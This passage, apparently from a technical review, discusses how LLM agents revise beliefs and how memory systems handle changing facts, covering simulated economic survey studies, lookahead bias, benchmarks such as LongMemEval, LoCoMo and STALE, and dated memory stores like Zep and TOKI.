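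Neither experiment shows whether a model revises its expectations correctly. Liu and colleagues obtained a new forecast at every point in each test subject's life, so one could follow how the forecasts change as events accumulate. But LifeSentence gives a single answer without a probability, so its forecast could be the same whether a diagnosis made it slightly or much more confident that someone will soon retire.

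## Simulated households and news readers: do agents revise expectations as people do?

A model can predict the next event in someone's life without working out how much a piece of news should change that person's mind. Economists study how people revise their expectations with surveys in which people state an expectation, such as next year's inflation, receive information, and then state the expectation again. Several teams have run similar experiments on simulated people. Few of their agents have an event archive, but the results suggest what an archive would need to contain for an agent to change its mind as a person does.

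### How far a belief should move

A standard rule for revising a numerical expectation comes from the Kalman filter, a method from 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements:

new belief = prior + K × (signal − prior)

The *prior* is the expectation before the news, the *signal* is the value implied by the news, and *K* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose someone expects 3% inflation and then reads a forecast of 5%. If K is 0.4, they close 40% of the gap, and their new expectation is 3 + 0.4 × (5 − 3) = 3.8%. This is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 on the prior and 0.4 on the signal.

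K depends on the error variances of the prior, P, and the signal, R: K = P / (P + R). With P = 2 and R = 3, K is 0.4. The update reduces the variance of the belief to (1 − 0.4) × 2 = 1.2, so a second, independent forecast of 5% has a K of 1.2 / 4.2 = 0.29 and raises the expectation to 4.14%. A second report that only repeats the first should not change the belief.

Uncertainty also grows with time, because the economy changes. News should therefore shift an expectation from three years ago more than one from last week. An agent can make this adjustment only if it knows how old its prior is, which is a good reason to date the opinions in an archive as well as the events.

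In *EconAgent* (2023), an early economic simulation, households decide each month how much to work and spend after reflecting on recent months. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *EconAI* that this design treats each month as a separate choice. Their agents search a store of timestamped event summaries by embedding similarity and keep a running index of economic confidence. Each new value of the index is a weighted average of the old value (80% to 95%) and a new rating from the language model. This is the Kalman rule with K fixed between 0.05 and 0.2, so the index moves the same fraction of the way towards the new rating whether a crash is rumoured or confirmed.

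Developers have mostly judged such simulations by the economy they produce. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), EconAgent reproduces the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. An economy can show this pattern even if its households revise their expectations unrealistically. In *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared simulated households with respondents to the Survey of Consumer Expectations, an American household survey. The agents responded too weakly to trends and gave too narrow a range of answers.

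### Personal news and national news

In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) measured how much weight language models give to different kinds of news. In each trial, a model played either a 35-year-old managing a household's finances or the chief executive of a firm, and started from an expectation of 3% growth in household income or profits. The prompt then reported a 5% rise or fall in the household's income or the firm's performance, and a 5% rise or fall in national output. There were 720 trials, with 30 repetitions for each combination of three models, two roles and four sets of news.

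The table shows how many percentage points the forecast moved for each point of news.

| Model and role | Personal or company news | National news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, household | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, chief executive | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, household | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3, chief executive | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5, household | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The table leaves out Gemini's chief executive because Wang and Liu print the same average forecasts for it as for another model, Qwen, and the printed weights can't be calculated from those averages.

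News about the agent's own situation had more weight in every row, although for DeepSeek's household the difference is too small to matter. Wang and Liu expected chief executives to pay more attention to the national economy than households do. The executives did, but they also reacted more strongly to news about their own firms.

Wang and Liu also conclude that the models are irrational, because the weights on the prior and the two signals do not add up to one. The experiment can't establish this, because the prior was 3% in every trial and the data therefore cannot distinguish an agent that discounts its prior from one that is generally pessimistic. The models may also have read "a 5% increase" as something to add to the baseline. A weighted average of 3%, 5% and 5% can't exceed 5%, but after two pieces of good news DeepSeek, playing a chief executive, answered exactly 8%, the sum of 3%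 and 5%, in all 30 trials.

The same problem affects the claim that GPT-4o shows human-like loss aversion. Two pieces of bad news lowered its household forecast by 7.95 points, while two pieces of good news raised it by only 4.02. But the bad-news signal of −5% is eight points from the prior, and the good-news signal of +5% is only two points from it. An agent following the Kalman rule with the same K in both cases would react four times as strongly to the bad news, even with no aversion to losses.

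Wang and Liu also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 answers calculated from a rational rule, with weights of 0.4 for personal news and 0.2 for national news. The model's household weights fell from 1.02 and 0.62 to 0.42 and 0.22, so training can teach a model a rule for revising beliefs. Wang and Liu consider the result imperfect because the prior's weight came out at 0.95 instead of the intended 0.4. However, three of the four average forecasts were exactly 6%, 4% and 2%, which is what you get by adding 40% of the personal news and 20% of the national news to the full 3% prior. The training examples were probably calculated this way, and the model learned them correctly.

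None of these tests included people, so they can't show whether the models' weights are realistic.

### Households with priors and a news feed

Lin, Sun and Yan (2025), in *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, did compare their agents with people. Each simulated household has three modules, which are programs that collect information and insert it into the prompt:

- The personal module supplies a survey respondent's age, gender, education, politics and similar traits.
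- The prior module supplies the respondent's existing expectations, for example that prices will rise.
- The social media module supplies popular posts on the topic from the same period, assigned at random because nobody knows which posts the respondent saw.

Simulated experts have a professional biography instead of personal traits, and web search results instead of posts. No module contains a history, and the prior is a single set of expectations with no record of how the person arrived at them.

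The prompt also gives each agent one of five levels of confidence, with instructions for confident agents to rely on their priors and for unconfident ones to let other information influence them more. This amounts to setting a low K in the Kalman rule for confident agents and a high K for unconfident ones. If the confident agents then change their minds less, they are following an instruction, so the result is not evidence that the model has learned how people revise their beliefs.

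Lin and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 500 simulated households and 137 simulated experts predicted inflation and unemployment before and after an imagined shock, such as a $30 rise in the price of oil. In the second, homeowners and renters received a forecast that home prices would grow by 2% or 6% a year. The third used traits, priors and posts from 2024 to predict how Americans would answer the Michigan Survey of Consumers in 2025.

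The researchers binned the simulated and human answers and measured how similar the two distributions were in shape. The similarity averaged around 0.8 in most cases, where 1 is a perfect match, and never fell below 0.5. The simulations also reproduced some differences between groups. For example, most simulated renters expected rising home prices to leave them worse off, while most simulated homeowners did not. The agents' answers varied less than people's, as in most simulations of this kind.

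When components were removed one at a time, the match between the distributions worsened most without the priors or without the opening instructions, which define the agent's role and explain how to use the modules. A model given only these instructions did worst.

The other modules had more effect on the reasons the agents gave. Lin and colleagues turned each written explanation into a diagram of causes and effects, such as higher oil prices raising firms' costs and then consumer prices. The overlap with human diagrams ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 for the full agents and from 0.28 to 0.53 for the model with only the opening instructions. Without web searches, the experts no longer mentioned the central bank. Without personal traits, households mentioned politics less often, and without the posts their explanations became more alike.

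These are good reasons to give an agent both a prior and some outside information. But an agent that explains itself as people do may not have used that reasoning to reach its number, and similar distributions of answers from agents and people do not show that the right agents changed their minds. The oil-price experiment could not show whether they did, because the traits and priors came from different people than the answers used for comparison. The prediction for 2025 would also need to be more accurate than a forecast that repeated the 2024 distribution.

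### Three comments and a change of mind

A more direct test is to measure the same people's views before and after they receive information. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs. The participants rated their agreement with a statement about each topic on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, and rated the statement again, which produced 1,173 pairs of ratings.

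Six language models then simulated each participant. Each model received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic, first rating and the same three comments, and predicted the second rating.

For five of the six models, the predictions were not significantly too high or too low on average. This is a weak test, since errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference, only 0.01 points, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest typical error, at 0.64, and Llama 3.3 70B the largest, at 0.90. For all six models, the distribution of second ratings differed significantly from the human one.

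The models changed position more often than people but by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. Participants ranked the three comments they had read, and the correlation between their rankings and the models' was close to zero for every model. People disagreed widely about which comment was best, but each model tended to favour the same ones no matter which person it was playing.

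The wording of the statement also affected some models. Gemini's simulated readers lowered their support by 0.54 points when the statement supported a basic income, but hardly changed it when the statement opposed one. Real readers lowered theirs by similar amounts in both cases (0.43 and 0.36).

The simulations became much worse when the models had to guess people's first ratings from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. The models predicted too few strong opinions, and all six were significantly biased when they predicted the second ratings from these guesses. When the models had the real first ratings, demographics and personality made little difference. In tests with three models, leaving them out did not consistently make the predictions better or worse.

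The most useful record for an agent that simulates opinions is therefore probably the person's latest statement on the subject. It may be useful largely because people often don't change their minds. Pohl and colleagues, like most of the panel studies, do not compare the models with a forecast that everyone repeats their first answer.

Pohl and colleagues warn of *simulation drift* in experiments with many rounds, where each simulated opinion becomes the starting point for the next. Even if the first opinions come from real people, small errors could accumulate until the starting points are no longer realistic. Their own experiment had only one round, so it supports this prediction but doesn't test it. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used 12 models to repeat an established study of opinions in social networks and found related problems.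 The models got the initial distribution of opinions wrong and then conformed to those around them more than people do.

### A 2008 respondent who has read about 2009

Suppose a model plays an American household in October 2008 and expects unemployment to rise sharply. The model may have inferred this from the collapse of Lehman Brothers the month before, or it may know from its training what happened in 2009. Ending the household's archive in 2008 does not remove that later knowledge, which is stored in the model's parameters.

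This *lookahead bias* can make simulated people seem better at forecasting than the real people they represent. In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025) found that simulated economists were often more accurate than real ones, especially over longer periods. They attribute this to information hidden in past human forecasts, but lookahead bias is an obvious alternative explanation.

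The usual remedy is an instruction in the prompt. In *LLM Survey Framework*, Wu, Xi and Xie (2025) told GPT-4.1 which month it was answering in and not to rely on anything that happened later. To test the instruction, they asked 200 simulated Americans whether they knew of six events, including the attacks of September 11 and the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers. The share who said yes was 0% to 5% in the months before each event and 98% to 100% soon afterwards.

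Wu and colleagues then used simulated households to repeat an experiment from 2018 to 2023 in which American households learned the recent inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's target or its forecast. Both real and simulated households responded strongly to this information when inflation was low and much less when it was high. The simulated responses matched the human ones less closely from one survey to the next, with a correlation of 0.31 across all three kinds of information and a slightly negative correlation for the Federal Reserve's forecast.

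They also followed simulated households for a year after telling them the inflation rate in 2018. The effect on their expectations halved within three months and disappeared within a year, roughly as in human studies. But the monthly prompts gave only the date and asked for a new expectation, so any news that changed the agents' expectations had to come from the model's training. The experiment therefore depends on the model remembering events up to the stated month and ignoring everything after it.

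A model can deny having heard of Lehman's bankruptcy and still let it affect a forecast, so asking about an event by name is an easy test to pass. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts directly. They gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the questions had been settled before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. If the instruction worked, the models should have been equally accurate on both groups. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in accuracy, and 33% for questions about politics and world affairs.

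The later questions could have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had more recent training data, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because about 98% of the explanations did not mention later events.

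In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models obey a cutoff date, using a method that does not require questions from after the training period. They gave three open models real figures for American growth, inflation and interest rates, and told them to ignore everything after a cutoff three years before those figures. One version of the prompt gave a current date that matched the figures, and the other gave February 2030. A model that obeyed the cutoff should make the same forecasts in both versions, since the economic information is identical.

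All three models failed. Given figures from November 2008, they made gloomier forecasts when the prompt included the real date, because they usually took the figures as the start of a recession. They may have used only what a forecaster would have known at the time, but the cutoff excluded even that. A second test, which set the cutoff at the date of the figures, produced a clearer example of hindsight. When asked for an inflation forecast as of August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

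Eliseev and Seleznev caution against reading too much into either result. A model could pass because later knowledge affects both forecasts equally. It could also fail without any hindsight, for example because it treats the year 2030 as unusual or mistakes today's date for the cutoff.

A more reliable solution is to train a separate model for each period. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a series of models, each trained only on text up to a given year. Each model becomes steadily worse at predicting text written after its cutoff year. These models are lower in quality because each learned from only about 100 billion tokens, and Eliseev and Seleznev note that models of this kind are far smaller than the leading ones.

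Researchers can instead simulate surveys conducted after a model's training ended, as Lin and colleagues tried to do with the 2025 Michigan survey. Even then, leakage of later information is hard to rule out. Their simulated households mentioned the 2025 Trump tariffs, although the posts they were given dated from 2024. The posts may have discussed tariffs Trump proposed during the election campaign, or the model, released in July 2025, may have been trained on text about the tariffs that followed.

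## LongMemEval and the memory stores that record when a fact was true

Lookahead bias is less of a problem for an assistant that remembers one user's private conversations, because the model did not read them in training. *LongMemEval* (2024), by Wu, Wang and colleagues, is the usual test for such assistants. Some of its 500 questions concern facts that have changed, and others concern when things happened. Systems that store dated events have scored very well on it, but they differ in what they do with an old fact when a new one arrives.

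### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues began with a list of 164 topics that a user might mention to an assistant, such as commuting, pets and house moves. A language model generated users with matching backgrounds and proposed questions about them. Human experts kept about one question in twenty, usually after rewriting it. For each remaining question, two models simulated the conversations that contain the evidence. The model playing the user mentioned the key fact only in passing, for example by bringing up a car bought last month while asking about car insurance.

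The researchers hid these conversations among unrelated ones and gave each a date. The standard version, LongMemEval-S, has about 50 conversations per question, or 115,000 tokens. A longer version has 500 conversations and about 1.5 million tokens.

Vectorize, a vendor of agent memory, includes a question about an updated fact on a results page. In May 2023 the user says they have attended three sessions of a bereavement support group, and in October they say they have attended five. The question, from November, is how many sessions the user attended, and the correct answer is five.

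One question about time is how many days before the "Rack Fest" the user took part in an event called "Turbocharged Tuesdays". The answer is four. In the copy of the data on Hugging Face, both relevant conversations took place on 28 June 2023, so the agent can't get the answer from their timestamps. It has to work out from the user's messages when each event happened.

GPT-4o grades the answers and agrees with human experts more than 97% of the time. Its instructions for updated facts are to accept an answer that repeats the old value if the updated value is right. This is fair to an answer such as "three by May and five by October", but it may also allow an answer that gives both numbers without clearly choosing one, which is contradictory recall.

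### Full history and dated retrieval with the same model

Two papers let us compare reading the full history with searching a dated store. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial store that gives each fact a start date and, where appropriate, an end date. *Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts dated events from conversations and also keeps the original text. In both cases the developers tested their own system. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LongMemEval-S.

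| Answering model | Method | All questions | Updated facts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Full history | 55.4 | 76.9 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Zep | 63.8 | 74.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | Full history | 60.2 | 78.2 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | Zep | 71.2 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o | Chronos | 92.6 | 96.2 | 90.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 95.6 | 100 | 95.5 |

With GPT-4o, Zep scored 11 percentage points higher than the full history, which Rasmussen and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 18.5%. It also shortened the prompt from 115,000 tokens to 1,600 and the wait for an answer from 29 seconds to under 3. Zep did worse than the full history on questions about what the assistant had said earlier (80.4% against 94.6%), possibly because those details were lost when Zep extracted facts.

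On questions about updated facts, Zep raised GPT-4o's score but slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini built the store in both cases, so the difference probably arose when the answering model read the facts and their dates. Rasmussen and colleagues likewise suspect that weaker models have trouble understanding the dates.

With GPT-4o, Chronos scored 32 points more than full-history prompting, but dated events don't account for all of that gain. For each question, Chronos also has Gemini 3 Flash, a much newer model than GPT-4o, write advice on what to look for. Another model reranks the search results, and GPT-4o can search several times. On a sample of 116 questions, removing the advice lowered Chronos's score from 93.1% to 78.4%.

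Removing the dated events reduced the score to 58.6%. The drop probably overstates the events' value, because Chronos was then searching the raw conversations with a system designed around events. Wu and colleagues had already achieved 67% with GPT-4o on the much longer version of the benchmark by retrieving the ten exchanges most similar to the question.

Without the extracted events, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only three fewer of the 116 questions correctly, and it got one more question about time right. The retrieved conversations still had date headings, and a stronger model can apparently work out the order of events from those. The extracted events therefore seem to have mattered mainly for GPT-4o.

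Sen and colleagues list no full-history score for Opus 4.6. Their full-history scores for GPT-4o match Zep's in every category, so they presumably come from the same run. Neither paper shows how well a recent model does when it reads all 115,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 87% to 92% when they gave it only the conversations containing the evidence, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding them in a long prompt.

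### Flaws in LongMemEval and LoCoMo

The scores in the table come from LongMemEval-S. Penfield Labs objects in *We audited LoCoMo* that this version fits inside current context windows, so it tests how well a model handles a long prompt instead of testing memory.

Some reference answers are wrong. Sen and colleagues found that the official answer to a question about how many projects the user has led is two, although the history mentions more than three. They also found that the grader rejected a reasonable answer about sneezing. The benchmark's own notes, copied by Ecosyste.ms, say that its makers cleaned up the unrelated conversations in September 2025 because some interfered with the correct answers. Earlier scores, including Zep's, are therefore not strictly comparable with scores on the cleaned version. When scores are as high as Chronos's, such errors could determine which system ranks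 first.

The conversations are also tidier than a real archive. Wu and colleagues chose unrelated conversations that would not contradict the evidence, so a system has few misleading changes to sort out. The benchmark is also a weak test of as-of accuracy. One question asks for the user's last name before a name change, but Vectorize's results show that the user gave the old and new names in the same message, so a store could answer correctly without keeping any history.

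LoCoMo, the other common benchmark, has ten long conversations between pairs of speakers and about 1,500 questions in its usual form. Wu and colleagues note that it does not test updated facts. According to Penfield Labs, 6.4% of its answer key is wrong and its grader accepts up to 63% of intentionally wrong answers. Small differences in LoCoMo scores are therefore weak evidence that one memory system is better than another.

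### Three ways to record Anna's move

Suppose the archive has listed Anna's home as Leeds since 2016. On 10 January 2026 she tells her assistant that she has lived in Bristol since 1 September 2025, when her lease began. The program can add the new fact without changing the old one, replace the old one, or keep the old one and give it an end date.

If the program only adds records, the model can still answer a question about 2020. But the prompt may include both the old and the new home, and the model must work out which is current. Chronos takes this approach, storing every mention of a workplace, for example, as a separate event and leaving the model to find the latest. With Opus 4.6 it got a perfect score on updated facts, which shows that a strong model can do well with a store that never marks a fact as ended, at least when the user has stated the change.

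Zhou and Han (2025), in *A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, also avoid replacing stored records. Their program rewrites conversations as self-contained statements, for example that Bob spent five days in Tokyo in March 2024 to attend a symposium. Each statement has a date and a pointer to the messages it came from. This makes each record easier to understand out of context, but the model still has to compare records to determine what is true now.

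Replacing an old record makes the current fact easy to look up. In Mem0, as *GASim* (2026) describes it, a language model compares new information with similar stored records and chooses whether to add a record, update one, delete one or do nothing. If the model changes Anna's home from Leeds to Bristol, the agent no longer has a record of where she lived in 2020. Mem0's graph version avoids this by marking outdated relationships as invalid.

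A summary can lose facts more gradually, because the model rewrites the whole text whenever something new arrives. Wu and colleagues saw this in their August 2024 tests of ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT usually recorded the relevant facts at once but often altered them later while compressing its notes. With GPT-4o, it answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 92% when the model read the same short histories directly.

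### What happens when a model keeps rewriting its memory

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from repeatedly rewriting memories. In the main experiments, agents solved visual puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into another. The agents kept written lessons from earlier puzzles and updated them as they went.

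GPT-5.4 first solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and try the same puzzles again. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in a single pass, but when it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it was solving only 10 of them by the tenth round.

Because the researchers had selected puzzles that GPT-5.4 could already solve, a few of the original successes may have been lucky. In a larger and more convincing test, with ten runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The selection of puzzles can't explain the drop between the first round and the tenth.

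In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do to its lessons and compared the results with those from keeping the raw records of past puzzles.

| What the memory allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewriting existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adding lessons, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adding and deleting lessons, but not editing them | 64.0% |
| Adding lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
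| Keeping raw records and writing no lessons | 76.6% |

Raw records did best, scoring 33 points higher than lessons that the model could rewrite. Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step, but the table doesn't clearly support this. Scores rose only 7 points when the model could still see its old lessons but not edit them, and another 20 when the old lessons were hidden. Much of the damage seems to come from the model seeing faulty old lessons while it writes new ones. Even the best set of lessons scored lower than the raw records, so some information was already lost when the model first wrote a lesson.

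More capable agents had the same problem when they managed their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory and 80% with it, but fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still higher than its score without memory.

Lessons do sometimes outperform raw logs. In AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps, some versions of the lessons did better than every version of the raw logs with two of the four models. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that keeping the full history becomes harder as it grows.

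These experiments concern lessons about how to do a task, while an assistant's memory mostly contains facts about a person. A fact such as "Anna lives in Leeds" is easier to copy correctly than a general rule for solving puzzles, so the loss may be smaller for personal facts. But the ChatGPT results show that rewriting can damage those too. Keeping the original messages is an easy precaution that lets the program check a summary or rebuild a faulty one.

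### Closing a fact with an end date

Zep keeps the original messages as well as the facts it extracts from them. When Anna mentions her move, a language model extracts the fact that she lives in Bristol and uses the date of the message to interpret expressions such as "since September". It then compares the new fact with related ones in the store. If two facts contradict each other and overlap in time, Zep records that the old fact stopped being true when the new one became true. Zep's *What Is a Temporal Knowledge Graph?* calls this invalidating a fact instead of deleting it.

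Zep stores four dates with each fact. Two give the event time (when the fact became true and when it stopped being true). The other two give the record time (when the fact entered the store and when the store marked it as out of date). *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes another store that keeps both kinds of dates.

The table shows how a database can store Anna's move while keeping every earlier state of the archive available. Each period includes its start date but not its end date, so the two homes do not overlap on 1 September.

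| Row | Home | True from | True until | In the archive from | In the archive until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leeds | 2016 | No end known | 2016 | 10 January 2026 |
| B | Leeds | 2016 | 1 September 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Still there |
| C | Bristol | 1 September 2025 | No end known | 10 January 2026 | Still there |

The archive contained row A before Anna mentioned the move. Row B replaces row A and states the same fact with an end date, and row C adds her new home. Row A stays in the database but no longer counts as a current belief.

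To answer a question, the program needs an event time and a record time, and looks for rows whose two periods contain them.

- **Where did she live in 2020?** The event time is 2020 and the record time is today. Row B matches, so the answer is Leeds. Row C starts too late, and the archive has withdrawn row A.
- **What did we believe in 2024 about where she lived?** Both times are 2024. Only row A was in the archive then, so the answer is again Leeds, with no sign that she would leave.
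- **Where did she live in November 2025?** With today's record time, row C gives Bristol. With a record time of November 2025, row A gives Leeds, because the archive had not yet learned of the move.

An assistant that sent a parcel to Leeds in November 2025 was therefore wrong about Anna's address but acted on the best information it had.

Zep describes a more compact form, which combines rows A and B into a single fact with all four dates. The program can still reconstruct the belief from 2024, because the date on which the store marked the fact as ended shows that nobody knew of an end before then. But if someone later corrected the moving date to June, changing the end date again would erase the September date the store had held until then. Separate rows would keep both versions.

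A memory store can record dates without using them in its search. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves facts. Unlike Generative Agents and LifeMem, Zep does include each fact's start and end dates in the prompt, so the answering model at least has the information that Leeds has ended. Wu and colleagues instead filtered by date, using a model to infer the relevant period from the question. GPT-4o's inferences improved retrieval, but those of a small Llama model often made it worse. For the Rack Fest question, the Llama model wrongly limited the search to the preceding week.

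### Deciding which fact wins

A new message isn't always right. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient, Alice, whose record lists penicillin in one entry and amoxicillin in another, made in April. Zep gives priority to the newer information. TOKI offers this rule and three others: prefer the entry with higher confidence, wait for a clinician to confirm, or follow a written policy such as a hospital's list of approved drugs. Under every rule, TOKI keeps the rejected fact in an audit record that is excluded from ordinary searches.

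TOKI also logs each decision a language model makes between two contradictory facts. The same model might choose differently if given the same contradiction again, so rerunning the decision may not show which fact the archive held as true in 2024. Wang proves that, within the paper's formal model, keeping such a log is necessary for repeated decisions to agree. Of the eight systems Wang compares, every existing one that uses a language model to settle contradictions allows at least one of three faults: decisions that change on repetition, corruption from simultaneous updates, or loss of the overwritten fact.

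The proofs concern how a store handles a contradiction once it has found one, and do not show that its answers are more accurate. Removing TOKI's memory layer lowered its score on 1,444 LoCoMo questions by 49 percentage points, but this shows only that the system relied on its memory. Wang says the comparison with other memory systems was too small to establish that TOKI is better.

### Someone has to notice that the old fact has ended

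End dates let a memory store record a change, but a program must first recognise the change and connect it to the right record. TOKI defines a contradiction as two facts with the same subject and relation, different values, and overlapping periods. "Anna lives in Leeds" and "Anna lives in Bristol" meet this definition if their periods overlap. "Anna rents a flat in Bristol" uses a different relation, so the store would not add an end date to the Leeds record unless the program had first translated renting into living there. The definition can also include facts that don't conflict. "Anna speaks English" and "Anna speaks French" have the same subject and relation but can both be true at the same time.

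The program can also get the date wrong, as with Anna's divorce. Zep instructs the model to use the message's date for facts in the present tense, and not to infer dates from related events. If Anna had written only "I live in Bristol now" on 10 January 2026, the store would record her as living in Leeds in November 2025, even if it also contained the lease.

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, measured these failures separately and checked the records in the prompt before the model wrote its answer. A benchmark that grades only answers would miss the error when the prompt contains both an old fact and the right one, and the model uses the right one.

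The main test used invented messages about people and projects, such as a change in the time of a meeting. Each fact had a *key*, a label for the thing that can change, such as "Alex's meeting time". When a new fact arrived with the same key, the program closed the old one. With correct keys, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70% when the store ignored the keys. The test overstates how often outdated values would appear in ordinary use, because 80% of its facts changed at least once.

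Once the store contained only current facts, a simple word search that also used the names of the people in the conversation did about as well as the researchers' more elaborate ranking. To prevent the recall of outdated facts, it was therefore much more important to mark the right facts as no longer true than to improve the search.

Deng and Sinchaisri next introduced errors into the keys. When the program failed to recognise 20% of updates, 37% of prompts contained an outdated value. When it gave 20% of updates the wrong key, 22.5% of questions lost their current value, because a new fact had closed an unrelated one. The second kind of error is harder to detect, because an agent that sees two addresses for Anna has some reason to check, while nothing in the prompt shows that her correct address is missing.

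Language models made this more dangerous error. The researchers reworded the messages and compared four small open models with a fixed set of rules for assigning keys. The rules missed 245 keys but never assigned a wrong one. With them, 78% of prompts contained the right value and no outdated or misattributed one. The models missed only 5 to 25 keys but filed 13 to 93 messages under the wrong key, and 56% to 64% of their prompts met the same standard. A developer who measured only how many updates each method recognised would have chosen a model over the rules, even though the rules produced more correct prompts.

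Results were much worse on LongMemEval, which has no ready-made list of things that can change. The researchers selected 32 questions on updated facts for which they could identify the old and new values exactly. The best methods gave both values the same key for only two questions, and 59% to 72% of prompts still contained the outdated value. Showing the model the existing keys raised correct matches from zero to two, but also made it reuse far more keys across unrelated questions.

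This is strong evidence that small models struggle to assign keys in open conversation. It is weaker evidence about current frontier models, which Deng and Sinchaisri did not test, and about Zep, which compares facts directly without needing a shared key. Wang cites another test, BeliefShift, in which models from seven families left up to 42% of contradictions between conversations unresolved.

### Wrong people and late records

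A program can retrieve a fact that is current but about the wrong person. In the invented messages, 12% of prompts included a fact about another person with the same first name. Restricting the search to the person taking part in the conversation removed these errors, but the program then found only 2% of the facts about anyone else. A method that estimated which person the user meant reduced the errors to 3% without this loss. It could not help with LoCoMo, where different speakers appear under the same name, such as John. A dated archive about Anna would have the same problem if her assistant stored facts about two colleagues called Tom under one name.

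Records can also arrive too late to be used. The word search took a fraction of a millisecond, while the embedding search took about 18 milliseconds and usually missed a 10-millisecond deadline. This delay hardly matters for most assistants, because the model took far longer to process the records than the search took to find them. Adding the records to the prompt increased the wait for the first word of the answer from about 0.3 to 1.2 seconds.

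Deng and Sinchaisri also checked how these errors affected the final answers of two small models. With correct keys, 93% of the larger model's answers contained the current value, compared with 70% when the store ignored the keys. With a word search over all records, telling the model to use the most recent dated record raised accuracy only from 63% to 65%, while removing the outdated records raised it to 84%. A developer using a small model therefore has good reason to close old facts in the store, even though Opus 4.6 did well in Chronos without this.

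Even with perfect keys, one of Anna's records would be out of date. Her message about Bristol closes the Leeds record, but the record that she cycles to work has a different key, so it stays open. STALE, another 2026 benchmark, tests whether agents notice that kind of change.

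## STALE (2026): memories made obsolete by events that never mention them

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from changes like the one to Anna's commute, which her message about moving to Bristol does not mention. The best model tested answered 55% of the questions correctly, and most memory systems scored below 10%. Systems that search for the consequences of each change do much better. But some of the benchmark's cases are debatable, because the new message makes the old belief doubtful without making it false.

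### Implicit conflict

Chao and colleagues call the problem *implicit conflict* and set two conditions for it:

- A new message, combined with general knowledge about the world, makes a belief based on an earlier message invalid.
- No message since the earlier one, including the new one, states outright that the belief has ended.

The conflict is explicit if Anna writes that she no longer cycles, as with the updated facts in LongMemEval, but implicit if she writes only that she has injured her knee.

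In a *Type I* conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, the archive lists Anna's home as Leeds, and she later mentions setting up the electricity in her new flat in Bristol. In a *Type II* conflict, the new message changes one attribute, which undermines a belief about another. Anna's knee injury, a change to her health, casts doubt on the record that she cycles to work. Type I cases test current-state accuracy when the user never announces the change, and Type II cases test propagation.

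### Writing the 400 scenarios

The benchmark has 200 scenarios of each type. For each scenario, Qwen3.5-Plus generated a fictional person and a sentence that reveals a lasting fact about them. The facts cover 103 everyday attributes, such as location, commute, pets and debt. GPT-5.2 then wrote a later sentence that conflicts with the earlier one without referring to it. For Type II, the prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to write like a mystery novelist who plants innocuous clues.

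GPT-5.2 also checked that each pair was plausible, conflicting and implicit. At least one member of the research team then reviewed each pair and could edit it, move it to the other type, or reject it, for instance if the conflict depended on a loose association.

Language models expanded each sentence into a short conversation. The researchers placed the two conversations among 48 unrelated ones from LongMemEval, making a history of about 150,000 tokens. They filtered out any unrelated conversation that contradicted the key facts or continued the story. They dated the questions so that the change would still matter. For example, if a user must keep a leg in a cast for six weeks, the questions are dated within those six weeks.

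### Three ways of asking

Each scenario has three questions, and the researchers put each one to the system separately. For Anna's knee, they might be:

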